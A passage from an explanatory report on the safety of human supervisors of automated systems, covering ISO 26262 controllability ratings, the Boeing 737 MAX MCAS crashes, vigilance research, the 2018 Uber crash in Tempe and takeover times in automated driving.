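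The result is an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. There are four, of which D is the most stringent and A the least, as *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) explains. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. For the most severe injuries, S3, the levels are:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
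| E4, high | B | C | D |

In the bottom row, a potentially fatal malfunction in everyday driving requires ASIL D if drivers can't control it, but only ASIL B if nearly all of them can. Among many other requirements, ASIL D limits dangerous hardware failures to fewer than one per 100 million hours. A manufacturer that is confident in the driver can therefore use a less demanding and presumably cheaper design. A practitioner writing for the University of York recalls many "lively debates" with colleagues about how likely a driver was to control a given hazard.

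To settle such a debate by experiment, a European industry code of practice from 2009 suggests exposing ordinary drivers to the malfunction. If at least 20 of them produce valid results and every one copes, the code accepts class C2. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three. If only 85% of drivers could cope, the chance that 20 out of 20 would do so is

> 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

So a perfect score is good evidence that more than 85% of drivers can cope. It is weaker evidence for the 90% the class requires, since a function that exactly 90% of drivers could control would pass about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Showing 90% with the usual 95% confidence takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 takes 299. According to the code, that is too much effort, so engineers commonly rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. The test can also fail a good design,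 because even if 99% of drivers can cope, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 won't.

If 85% of drivers can cope, that counts as reducing risk by a factor of about 7, and 90% counts as a factor of 10. Carmakers measure the share of drivers who can cope, while chemical companies measure the share of alarms that an operator answers correctly. Still, the risk reduction a carmaker can practically show by experiment is close to what a chemical company may claim for an operator.

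The standard assumes a driver in good condition, so the class doesn't account for drowsiness. Participants in an experiment are also unlikely to have spent the previous five hours watching software drive without error.

Becker and colleagues found out how much depends on that assumption. They assessed a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, and identified five hazards, such as steering too little, steering too much, or switching off unexpectedly. They rated each of them first for a level 2 car whose driver stays engaged, and then for the same level of automation with a driver who has stopped paying attention:

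| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Hands control to or from the driver improperly | B | D |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Four of the five hazards rise from B to D. The researchers included the inattentive driver because reports of people misusing level 2 systems, despite the warnings in owners' manuals, made inattention foreseeable. They also gave all five hazards a D at level 3, since an alert might not come early enough. They found no clear guidance in the standard for levels 4 and 5 and assumed C3, the worst class.

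This suggests a sensible rule for supervised AI. If a company can't show that its drivers stay engaged, it should engineer the software as though no driver were there, because the analysis finds the same hazards as it would without one. The company may still employ the driver as extra protection.

### Failures that ISO 26262 doesn't cover

Many of the failures that matter most for AI fall outside these ratings. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the risk assessment, applies to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes "nominal performance". A broken cable that disables the car's camera is a malfunction, but if every component works and the neural network classifies a cyclist as a shadow, the system has performed badly without malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this second kind of failure. The distinction makes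 little difference to the driver, who has to brake in both cases, and engineers have used the same driver experiments for both. But how often a network makes such errors depends on where and when the car drives, so engineers can't calculate the rate as they would for a cable failure.

*CoP ADF* (2022), a code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR, the European carmakers' research council, requires developers of level 3 cars to test the handover and ensure that drivers can control the transition back to manual driving when the system fails. It also has developers check for longer-term effects, including whether drivers lose skill or come to trust the function too much, which a single session with 20 first-time users of the car can't reveal.

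Controllability measures the driver's reaction to a fault, so it cannot be assessed in a car without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with "transferability", the car's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. Engineers would measure how quickly the car detects the fault, when the backup starts, how often it succeeds and where the car ends up. For any success rate they claim, they would also have to state the operating conditions, the type of fault and the statistical uncertainty.

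The proposal separates what the designers intended from what tests support. A plan for a car to pull onto the hard shoulder may be excellent, but it is of little use where parked lorries block the shoulder. The supplementary classes are only a suggestion to standards bodies, but a company that relies on a human could usefully report the same details about its supervisors.

### Nuclear plants: no credit in the first half hour

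A common rule of thumb in nuclear engineering is that a safety analysis may count on human action only after roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe until then. The length of this period and its legal force vary between countries and types of action, so 30 minutes is better read as a convention than as a universal regulation.

Under this convention, analysts don't have to guess how well operators would diagnose the problem in the first half hour of an accident. Operators may do exactly the right thing in the second minute. But alarms are most confusing at the start, when operators know least about what has happened, and a hurried wrong action can make things worse.

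A 30-minute rule can't be applied to a taxi, whose accidents are over in seconds, but the distinction between reacting and diagnosing still applies. Braking for a car that stops ahead is a practised reaction to an obvious cue, and drivers do it successfully every day. Working out why a machine is behaving strangely, and which of several procedures applies, takes much longer. A safety analysis that treats this diagnosis as a practised reaction will give the human too much credit.

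### The Boeing 737 MAX

That mistake contributed to two of the worst recent air disasters. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and followed a fixed rule that engineers had written.

The rule was based on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and one sensor reported an angle above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reported angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

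Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by America's transport accident investigators, the company assumed four things about the pilots:

1. They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way.
2. They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
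3. They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
4. They would follow the procedures they had memorised.

The procedure for a runaway stabiliser was to use two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed them.

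On that basis Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, meaning that it might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload, and that its probability had to be remote. The two worse classes are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". As with controllability in cars, the class determines how strict the safety requirements are, so an optimistic view of the pilots led to weaker requirements for MCAS.

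Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose going down. But the engineers did not simulate any of the faults that could make MCAS activate, so the tests left out the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading would set off all of these. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to work at lower speeds, pilots assessed the hazard in the simulator again and Boeing kept it in the same class.

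The safety analysis was unrealistic about the pilots, and it was equally wrong to treat them as independent of the fault. The same faulty sensor caused the emergency and set off many misleading warnings in the cockpit, so the pilots were least able to diagnose the problem when the analysis relied on them.

#### Three crews with the same fault

The NTSB describes three flights on which it happened. The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and the stick shaker ran for the entire flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. The captain then turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew used manual trim for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

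On 29 October a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots responded each time with the trim switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counteract the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure and told crews which signs to expect. On 10 March 2019, the fault appeared on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. This crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. Flight data from about half a minute before the crash suggest that the electric trim was on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all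 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346.

None of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches and still crashed, so testing only whether pilots recognise the problem would have been too narrow, even with all the alerts included.

#### Ninety-nine crews out of a hundred

American authorities estimated after the first crash that 99 out of 100 flight crews could successfully react within 10 seconds. Yet the FAA projected that MCAS could cause 15 more crashes (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*). Both figures can be right if the fault occurs about 1,500 times over the life of the fleet and one crew in 100 fails to correct it. Even a supervisor counted for a hundredfold risk reduction, ten times what HSE allows before stricter rules apply, would not have made up for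 a fault that common.

The 99% estimate also looks too high. If it were right, the chance of at least two out of three crews crashing would be about 1 in 3,400. The three flights are not a fair sample, since they came to investigators' attention because of the crashes, and two of them involved the same aircraft. But only a great deal of bad luck or selective reporting would reconcile them with the estimate.

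#### Taking the pilots' reaction time out of the safety case

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the safety of the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. It asked the FAA to apply the same requirements to other large passenger aircraft certified in the United States and to alert foreign regulators. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, then require manufacturers to use them. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, then require those systems to be installed.

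The NTSB quoted a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that had already found nobody had a way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. Boeing and the FAA kept relying on assumptions about that error for another 17 years.

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to return in November 2020. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) mostly describes changes to the aircraft itself. MCAS now compares both sensors, so one false reading should no longer activate it. It can push the nose down only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more training, so the safety case still depends partly on the pilots.

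But the FAA changed what the safety case could assume about the pilots. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight could no longer depend on how quickly they carried out an emergency procedure. While applying this requirement, Boeing and the FAA found another fault in the flight control computers that would have needed a timely response from the pilots. The fault was extremely unlikely, and under the old assumptions the pilots might have counted as a sufficient safeguard. Boeing instead installed a monitor that compares the computers and automatically shuts down a false stabiliser command.

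## Noticing that the system is failing

The 737 MAX pilots knew something was wrong because the control column was shaking and their instruments disagreed. A person supervising driving software often has no such warning. When the software misreads a scene, the car may keep moving smoothly and the screen may look normal. The only sign of trouble is that the car isn't slowing down for a cyclist when it should. The supervisor has to notice this, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at noticing rare events during a long, quiet watch.

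### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer a watch lasted, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter about tank crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

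Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's extremely dull test. A volunteer watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, the decline in a person's detection of rare signals the longer they watch.

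*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%. A chemical company can claim a tenfold risk reduction from an operator only if the operator catches at least 90% of alarms. None of these groups reached that level, even at the start. By the end, two of them would have justified claiming only about a twofold reduction.

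These percentages don't apply directly to a driver. The laboratory signals were mostly brief and easy to overlook, while a car drifting towards a kerb may be visible for several seconds. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect longer signals better, though the benefit levels off at about four seconds. But someone who gets 30 signals an hour has far more to do than a supervisor whose car fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and nobody has run Mackworth's experiment with a rate as low as one signal a year.

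The decline may also be smaller than is usually thought. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of people watching for simple visual signals. For stationary signals, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner was scathing about the evidence and found no study that fully met the review's methodological standards. Most volunteers had hardly practised, and few researchers had established how many signals the same people would detect outside a long watch. If Teichner was right, the length of the shift matters less than how well people watch after the first half hour.

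Results from more realistic tasks are mixed. In an FAA experiment from the 1970s, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with ten changes to detect in each half hour. They took significantly longer to detect the changes as the session went on. Such delays matter in tasks like driving, where detecting a problem late can be as bad as missing it. But in other experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 signal sources showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

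A London street is also much livelier than a radar screen. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reserve the word "vigilance" for situations like a long, empty motorway, and call the effort of driving through rush-hour traffic "sustained attention". City traffic probably keeps a supervisor awake, but laboratory volunteers detect fewer signals when more harmless events surround the signals, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. For the supervisor of a good system, nearly everything in the street is a harmless event, because the car deals with it correctly.

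Practice helps with some of this. In one experiment, performance declined only on tasks that required deliberate thought, and held steady on tasks that people had practised hundreds of times until they became automatic. Experienced drivers automatically brake when the car ahead brakes, but most people have never practised checking whether the software is about to brake.

### Rare failures and a perfectly alert supervisor

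People also miss more signals when signals are rare, for reasons unrelated to boredom. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed volunteers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied between 2% and 36%. When larger discs were more common, people detected a greater share of them, but they also reported more that weren't there.

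Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance around 1960, explains the pattern. A person can miss a signal because it is hard to tell apart from everything else, or because they demand a lot of evidence before reporting one. Someone who demands less evidence catches more signals and raises more false alarms.

For a supervisor, demanding more evidence as failures become rarer is perfectly rational. Suppose the car does something slightly odd. Let p be the probability that an odd moment is a dangerous failure, H the harm done by an uncorrected failure, and C the average harm done by a needless intervention. Intervening reduces the expected harm only if

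> strength of the evidence > (1 − p)/p × C/H

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the supervisor would be to see this if the car were failing than if it were fine. When p falls by a factor of 10, the supervisor needs evidence about 10 times as strong.

The table shows how this affects the miss rate if an uncorrected failure is 100 times as harmful as a needless intervention and failures look, on average, three standard deviations more alarming than harmless oddities.

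| Odd moments that are failures | Evidence needed | Failures missed | Harmless moments that trigger an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 51% | 0.1% |

This imaginary supervisor never gets tired or looks away, but still misses half of all failures once they are rare enough. An operator could tell the supervisor to intervene whenever in doubt. In the bottom row, applying the top row's standard of evidence would catch about 45 more failures per million odd moments, but cause roughly 66,000 more needless interventions. Under these assumptions, that would do far more harm than good.

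Better software still helps this supervisor, reducing missed failures per million odd moments from about 670 to 230 to 51. So in this example, rational caution produces the valley of degraded supervision only if attention also fades.

Researchers disagree about how much of the vigilance decrement comes from caution and how much from attention. One early study attributed it to growing caution, and another to a declining ability to tell signals apart. A third possible cause is lapses, in which people look away or start thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a recent study that found all three effects, and later studies that found only growing caution and lapses.

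Whether a supervisor is being cautious or has stopped paying attention matters for the safety case, because a cautious supervisor will still react to a blatant enough failure, such as a car heading straight for a wall, while one whose attention has lapsed will miss even the most blatant failure.

### Complacency, and the job that automation leaves behind

Over weeks and months of working with a machine that rarely fails, supervisors also come to monitor it less closely than its failures warrant. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. On their account, people shift their attention from the task the machine handles well to those they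 have to do themselves.

Checking a reliable machine only occasionally is often sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency, since even an ideal monitor would sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine failed. Before calling someone complacent, an investigator should therefore work out how often that person ought to have looked. The argument is a fair defence of a plant operator with forty instruments, but a weaker defence of a safety driver, who has one main thing to watch and may have only two or three seconds to react.

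Drivers seem to pay less attention as they get used to automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2020 on 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for a month. Ten had a Volvo that could both steer and control its speed (level 2 automation). By the end of the month, these ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. But the sample was small, nobody was paying the drivers to supervise, and the researchers recorded signs of inattention rather than missed hazards.

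An attentive driver may also misunderstand what the machine is doing. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study of how to assess car displays and controls, calls this mode confusion. For example, a car slows down on a hill and the driver concludes that it has detected the traffic ahead, or a symbol on the screen suggests that the car has detected a pedestrian when it hasn't. The driver may then see no reason to brake, even while looking straight at the hazard.

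In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to produce jobs like this. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with whatever the designers couldn't automate. The remaining work is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. An automatic alarm could do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed.

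Bainbridge also pointed out that it is odd to ask an operator to check a machine's decisions if the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator. This objection has less force for driving than for industrial control, because an ordinary driver can tell that a car shouldn't hit a pedestrian, however good its software is at choosing a lane. But the argument about watching applies fully to driving, and it gets stronger as the machine improves.

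### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was then developing its own driving software and testing it in modified Volvos. A trained employee was sitting behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and its supervisor did in the last six seconds:

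| Seconds before impact | Software | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; the predicted path is either stationary or along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
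| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly in the car's path; too late to steer around; a one-second delay in braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

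The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. Uber knew that people did this, because its supervisors routinely encountered them and its training course simulated them with motorised dummies.

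Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the supervisor time to take control, but the software did not alert the supervisor when it began. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it just to make the collision less severe. The design therefore depended on the supervisor noticing the emergency without help.

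An attentive person could probably have done so. The street lights were working well enough, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB calculated that the supervisor would have had two to four seconds to start responding. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

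#### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off while its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its standard system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, even if the driver did nothing. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre that recreated the crash with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

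Uber also cut the crew of its test cars from two employees to one in the autumn of 2017 so that it could run more cars. Previously, one employee had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After the change, the driver did both jobs, with a tablet that made the recording easier. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two employees per car (Fortune, 2019).

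Finally, Uber rarely checked what its supervisors were doing. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers usually looked at the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 supervisors who had broken the ban on using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of the supervisor in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

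The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

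#### Was it complacency?

Htin's legal commentary, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, attributes the supervisor's behaviour to the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over a long watch. But the supervisor's account started streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention can't have worn down over the course of the watch. The NTSB also found no evidence of fatigue.

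The NTSB blamed complacency instead, which is more plausible. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Someone who has watched a car handle the same junctions dozens of times may well conclude that it can manage without her for a few seconds. But we can't tell from one crash whether she had come to trust the car too much or would have watched television in any boring job. The 18 other violations suggest that the problem went beyond one employee.

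A company writing a safety case has to allow for both explanations, because either one leaves nobody watching the road.

### What the remedies change

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with nearly every remedy anyone had suggested. It put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away, shortened shifts and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also revised the software and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, and by the time of the NTSB's report it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The NTSB said the second person and the cameras began to address the weaknesses in oversight. Because Uber made all these changes at once and drove slowly on a short route, it would be hard to tell from its later record which measure worked.

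**Driver-monitoring cameras** are the most direct response to the Tempe crash. Uber's new system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager, who reviewed the video. It would almost certainly have caught the Tempe driver, who looked at her phone for a third of the trip. But the camera records only where a driver is looking, so it can miss one who is daydreaming with her eyes on the road.

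Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car issued reminders when it detected too little force on the steering wheel. The drivers soon learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also became more likely to look away or do something else around the time of a reminder. The car monitored their hands rather than their eyes, so a good camera that tracks their eyes might do better. The study shows that alerts can change behaviour quickly, but not that the drivers noticed more hazards or had fewer crashes.

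**Alerts about the hazard itself** change the supervisor's task from noticing to responding, which people do much better. In Tempe, the software's own alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for anyone to use. Volvo's separate warning system would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, according to the same simulations. Combining sound and light works better than using either alone, at least in laboratory vigilance tasks. But a warning system sensitive enough to catch nearly everything will also raise many false alarms, and false alarms were the reason Uber delayed the brakes.

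**Two-person crews** can catch what one person misses, and a colleague's presence discourages distractions such as watching television. If each person misses 20% of failures and their lapses are unrelated, the pair misses only 4%. But their lapses may be related, because both have been watching the same uneventful road and each may rely on the other. If the second person misses half of the failures that the first one misses, the pair misses 10%. The second person in Uber's cars also had to record events, and a warning from the passenger seat takes time to give and act on. The NTSB considered the second person a valuable safeguard but did not estimate how many failures a pair would catch.

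**Shorter shifts** have the best experimental support, but they would probably have helped least in Tempe. In Mackworth's tests, a half-hour break after half an hour of watching fully restored performance. In a 1958 experiment, interrupting people for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Uber cut the maximum driving time before a compulsory break from 4.5 hours to two. That is better for fatigue, but most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first half hour, and the supervisor in Tempe had been driving for about 45 minutes.

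Simply telling people to pay attention has a poor record. Mackworth warned some volunteers to be on high alert when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Performance did improve sharply after a telephone message encouraged volunteers to try harder. Shalev calls this a motivating message, while *The vigilance decrement* counts the call as an interruption. An interruption would explain why the call worked and the warning didn't.

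The most promising remedy may be to give supervisors more failures to catch. Volunteers who start with frequent signals detect more of them after they become rare than volunteers who see few from the start. Feedback on performance also reduces the decline, but a supervisor gets feedback only if somebody knows that a failure occurred. Staged failures could provide both frequent signals and feedback. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, but staging failures safely in a moving car is much harder.

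The evidence for all of these measures is mostly about attention. The strongest evidence on what would have prevented the Tempe crash is about the car's automated systems. Volvo's automatic braking avoided the crash in most of the company's simulations, and Uber calculated that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Both companies were simulating their own products, but no comparable estimate exists for the cameras, the second person or the shorter shifts.

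### Why airline pilots do better

Airline pilots spend much of their time watching automation, and they are good at dealing with its problems. In 2013, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights, based on observations by trained observers in the cockpit. Since there are millions of flights a year and very few crashes, crews must be handling the great majority of these malfunctions adequately. This record is evidence against the claim that humans can't supervise machines.

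Part of the explanation is that a malfunction on one flight in five is frequent. A pilot who flies several times a week deals with one every week or two, and so keeps expecting them. Pilots also rehearse the dangerous ones in simulators. Many faults come with a warning light or message and a checklist, and at cruising altitude the crew usually has minutes to work through it. The crew includes two qualified pilots, each with a set of controls. A safety driver watching mature software may have none of these advantages.

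The 20% figure doesn't give a miss rate either. Observers can count a malfunction only if they or the crew notice it, and many malfunctions would do no harm even if ignored.

Pilots do less well when a fault develops quietly. Htin cites the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia in January 2021. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots did not check the instruments that showed it. When the autopilot then switched off, they could not recover from the dive. Htin argues that the system's reliability had made them complacent. This is a lawyer's reading of a single accident, so it cannot show how often pilots miss such faults. But these professional pilots had minutes to notice the fault and instruments that showed it, while the supervisor of a car has seconds and no instrument that shows what the software has failed to recognise.

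## Taking over in time, and watching several systems at once

After noticing that something is wrong, a supervisor still has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out before anyone gets hurt. This gives every supervised system a time budget:

> time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time left before harm

The time to act includes the time the action needs to take effect, since a car doesn't stop the moment its driver touches the brake. Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond immediately was an assumption about the total time from the start of a problem to an effective response. Fading attention lengthens that total because a supervisor takes longer to notice the problem.

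Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph is two seconds, or 27 metres, away from a fallen cyclist whom the software hasn't detected. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 13 metres, which leaves the driver 14 metres, or one second, to notice, understand, decide and press the pedal. A driver who is already watching the cyclist with a foot over the brake might manage it, but not one who has to look up first.

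An air traffic controller usually has minutes to intervene. Two airliners flying straight at each other from 60 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots, will be within five nautical miles of each other (a common minimum separation) in a little under four minutes. Understanding the situation takes most of that time, so reaction speed hardly matters. If software has been directing the traffic, the controller first has to find out where all the nearby aircraft are going, because turning an aircraft to avoid one conflict can create another.

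A supervisor may have hours to catch an error in a drug order. If a program recommends ten times the correct dose at 9 a.m. and the nurse is due to give it at 2 p.m., a pharmacist who needs two minutes to check an order has plenty of time. But if the program issues 400 orders that morning, the pharmacist can check only 150 of them in those five hours. So even several hours can be too short when one person supervises a system that makes many decisions.

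### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from a failure or a request to intervene until the human has effective control. The largest analysis of it, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

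Some of that range reflects how much time people had. The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In urgent situations, such as an imminent collision, the mean was 2.25 seconds, which is still more than twice the time available to the driver in the example above.

The researchers also compared conditions within the same experiments. The results marked with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies.

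| Condition | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Request shown only on a screen, compared with a sound* | 1.41 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 seconds |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 second |
| No request to take over, compared with a request | 0.58 seconds |

The fourth row makes these averages hard to apply to real supervisors. Volunteers in a driving simulator know that something is likely to happen within the hour, and by the second takeover they know roughly what, whereas every takeover is effectively the first for a driver whose car fails dangerously once in several years.

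Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover times between crude and realistic test setups, but their "realistic" category combined those five studies with 40 that used moving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a more recent review, warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The 2.72-second figure is therefore too rough to use in a safety case, though it can help someone design an experiment.

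Most of these studies also measure takeover time only until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane without checking the mirror would therefore record a fast takeover. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the large analysis, stress in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis did not examine the quality of takeovers. To measure quality, other researchers record how sharply the driver brakes and steers, how much room the car leaves around the obstacle, and how close it comes to a collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites studies in which mental load and the driver's understanding of the situation also affected how well the takeover went.

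Faster takeovers can be worse ones. One of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that people with more time took over more slowly but better. Operators who train supervisors to react as fast as possible may therefore get quicker takeovers but more crashes.

### The slow tail

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how often the supervisor is too late. Suppose 95 takeovers out of 100 take two seconds and the other five take 16 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, almost exactly the figure from the large analysis. If harm follows five seconds after the failure, the supervisor misses 5% of failures. If better training cuts the fast takeovers to 1.5 seconds, the average falls to about 2.2 seconds, but the supervisor still misses 5% of failures.

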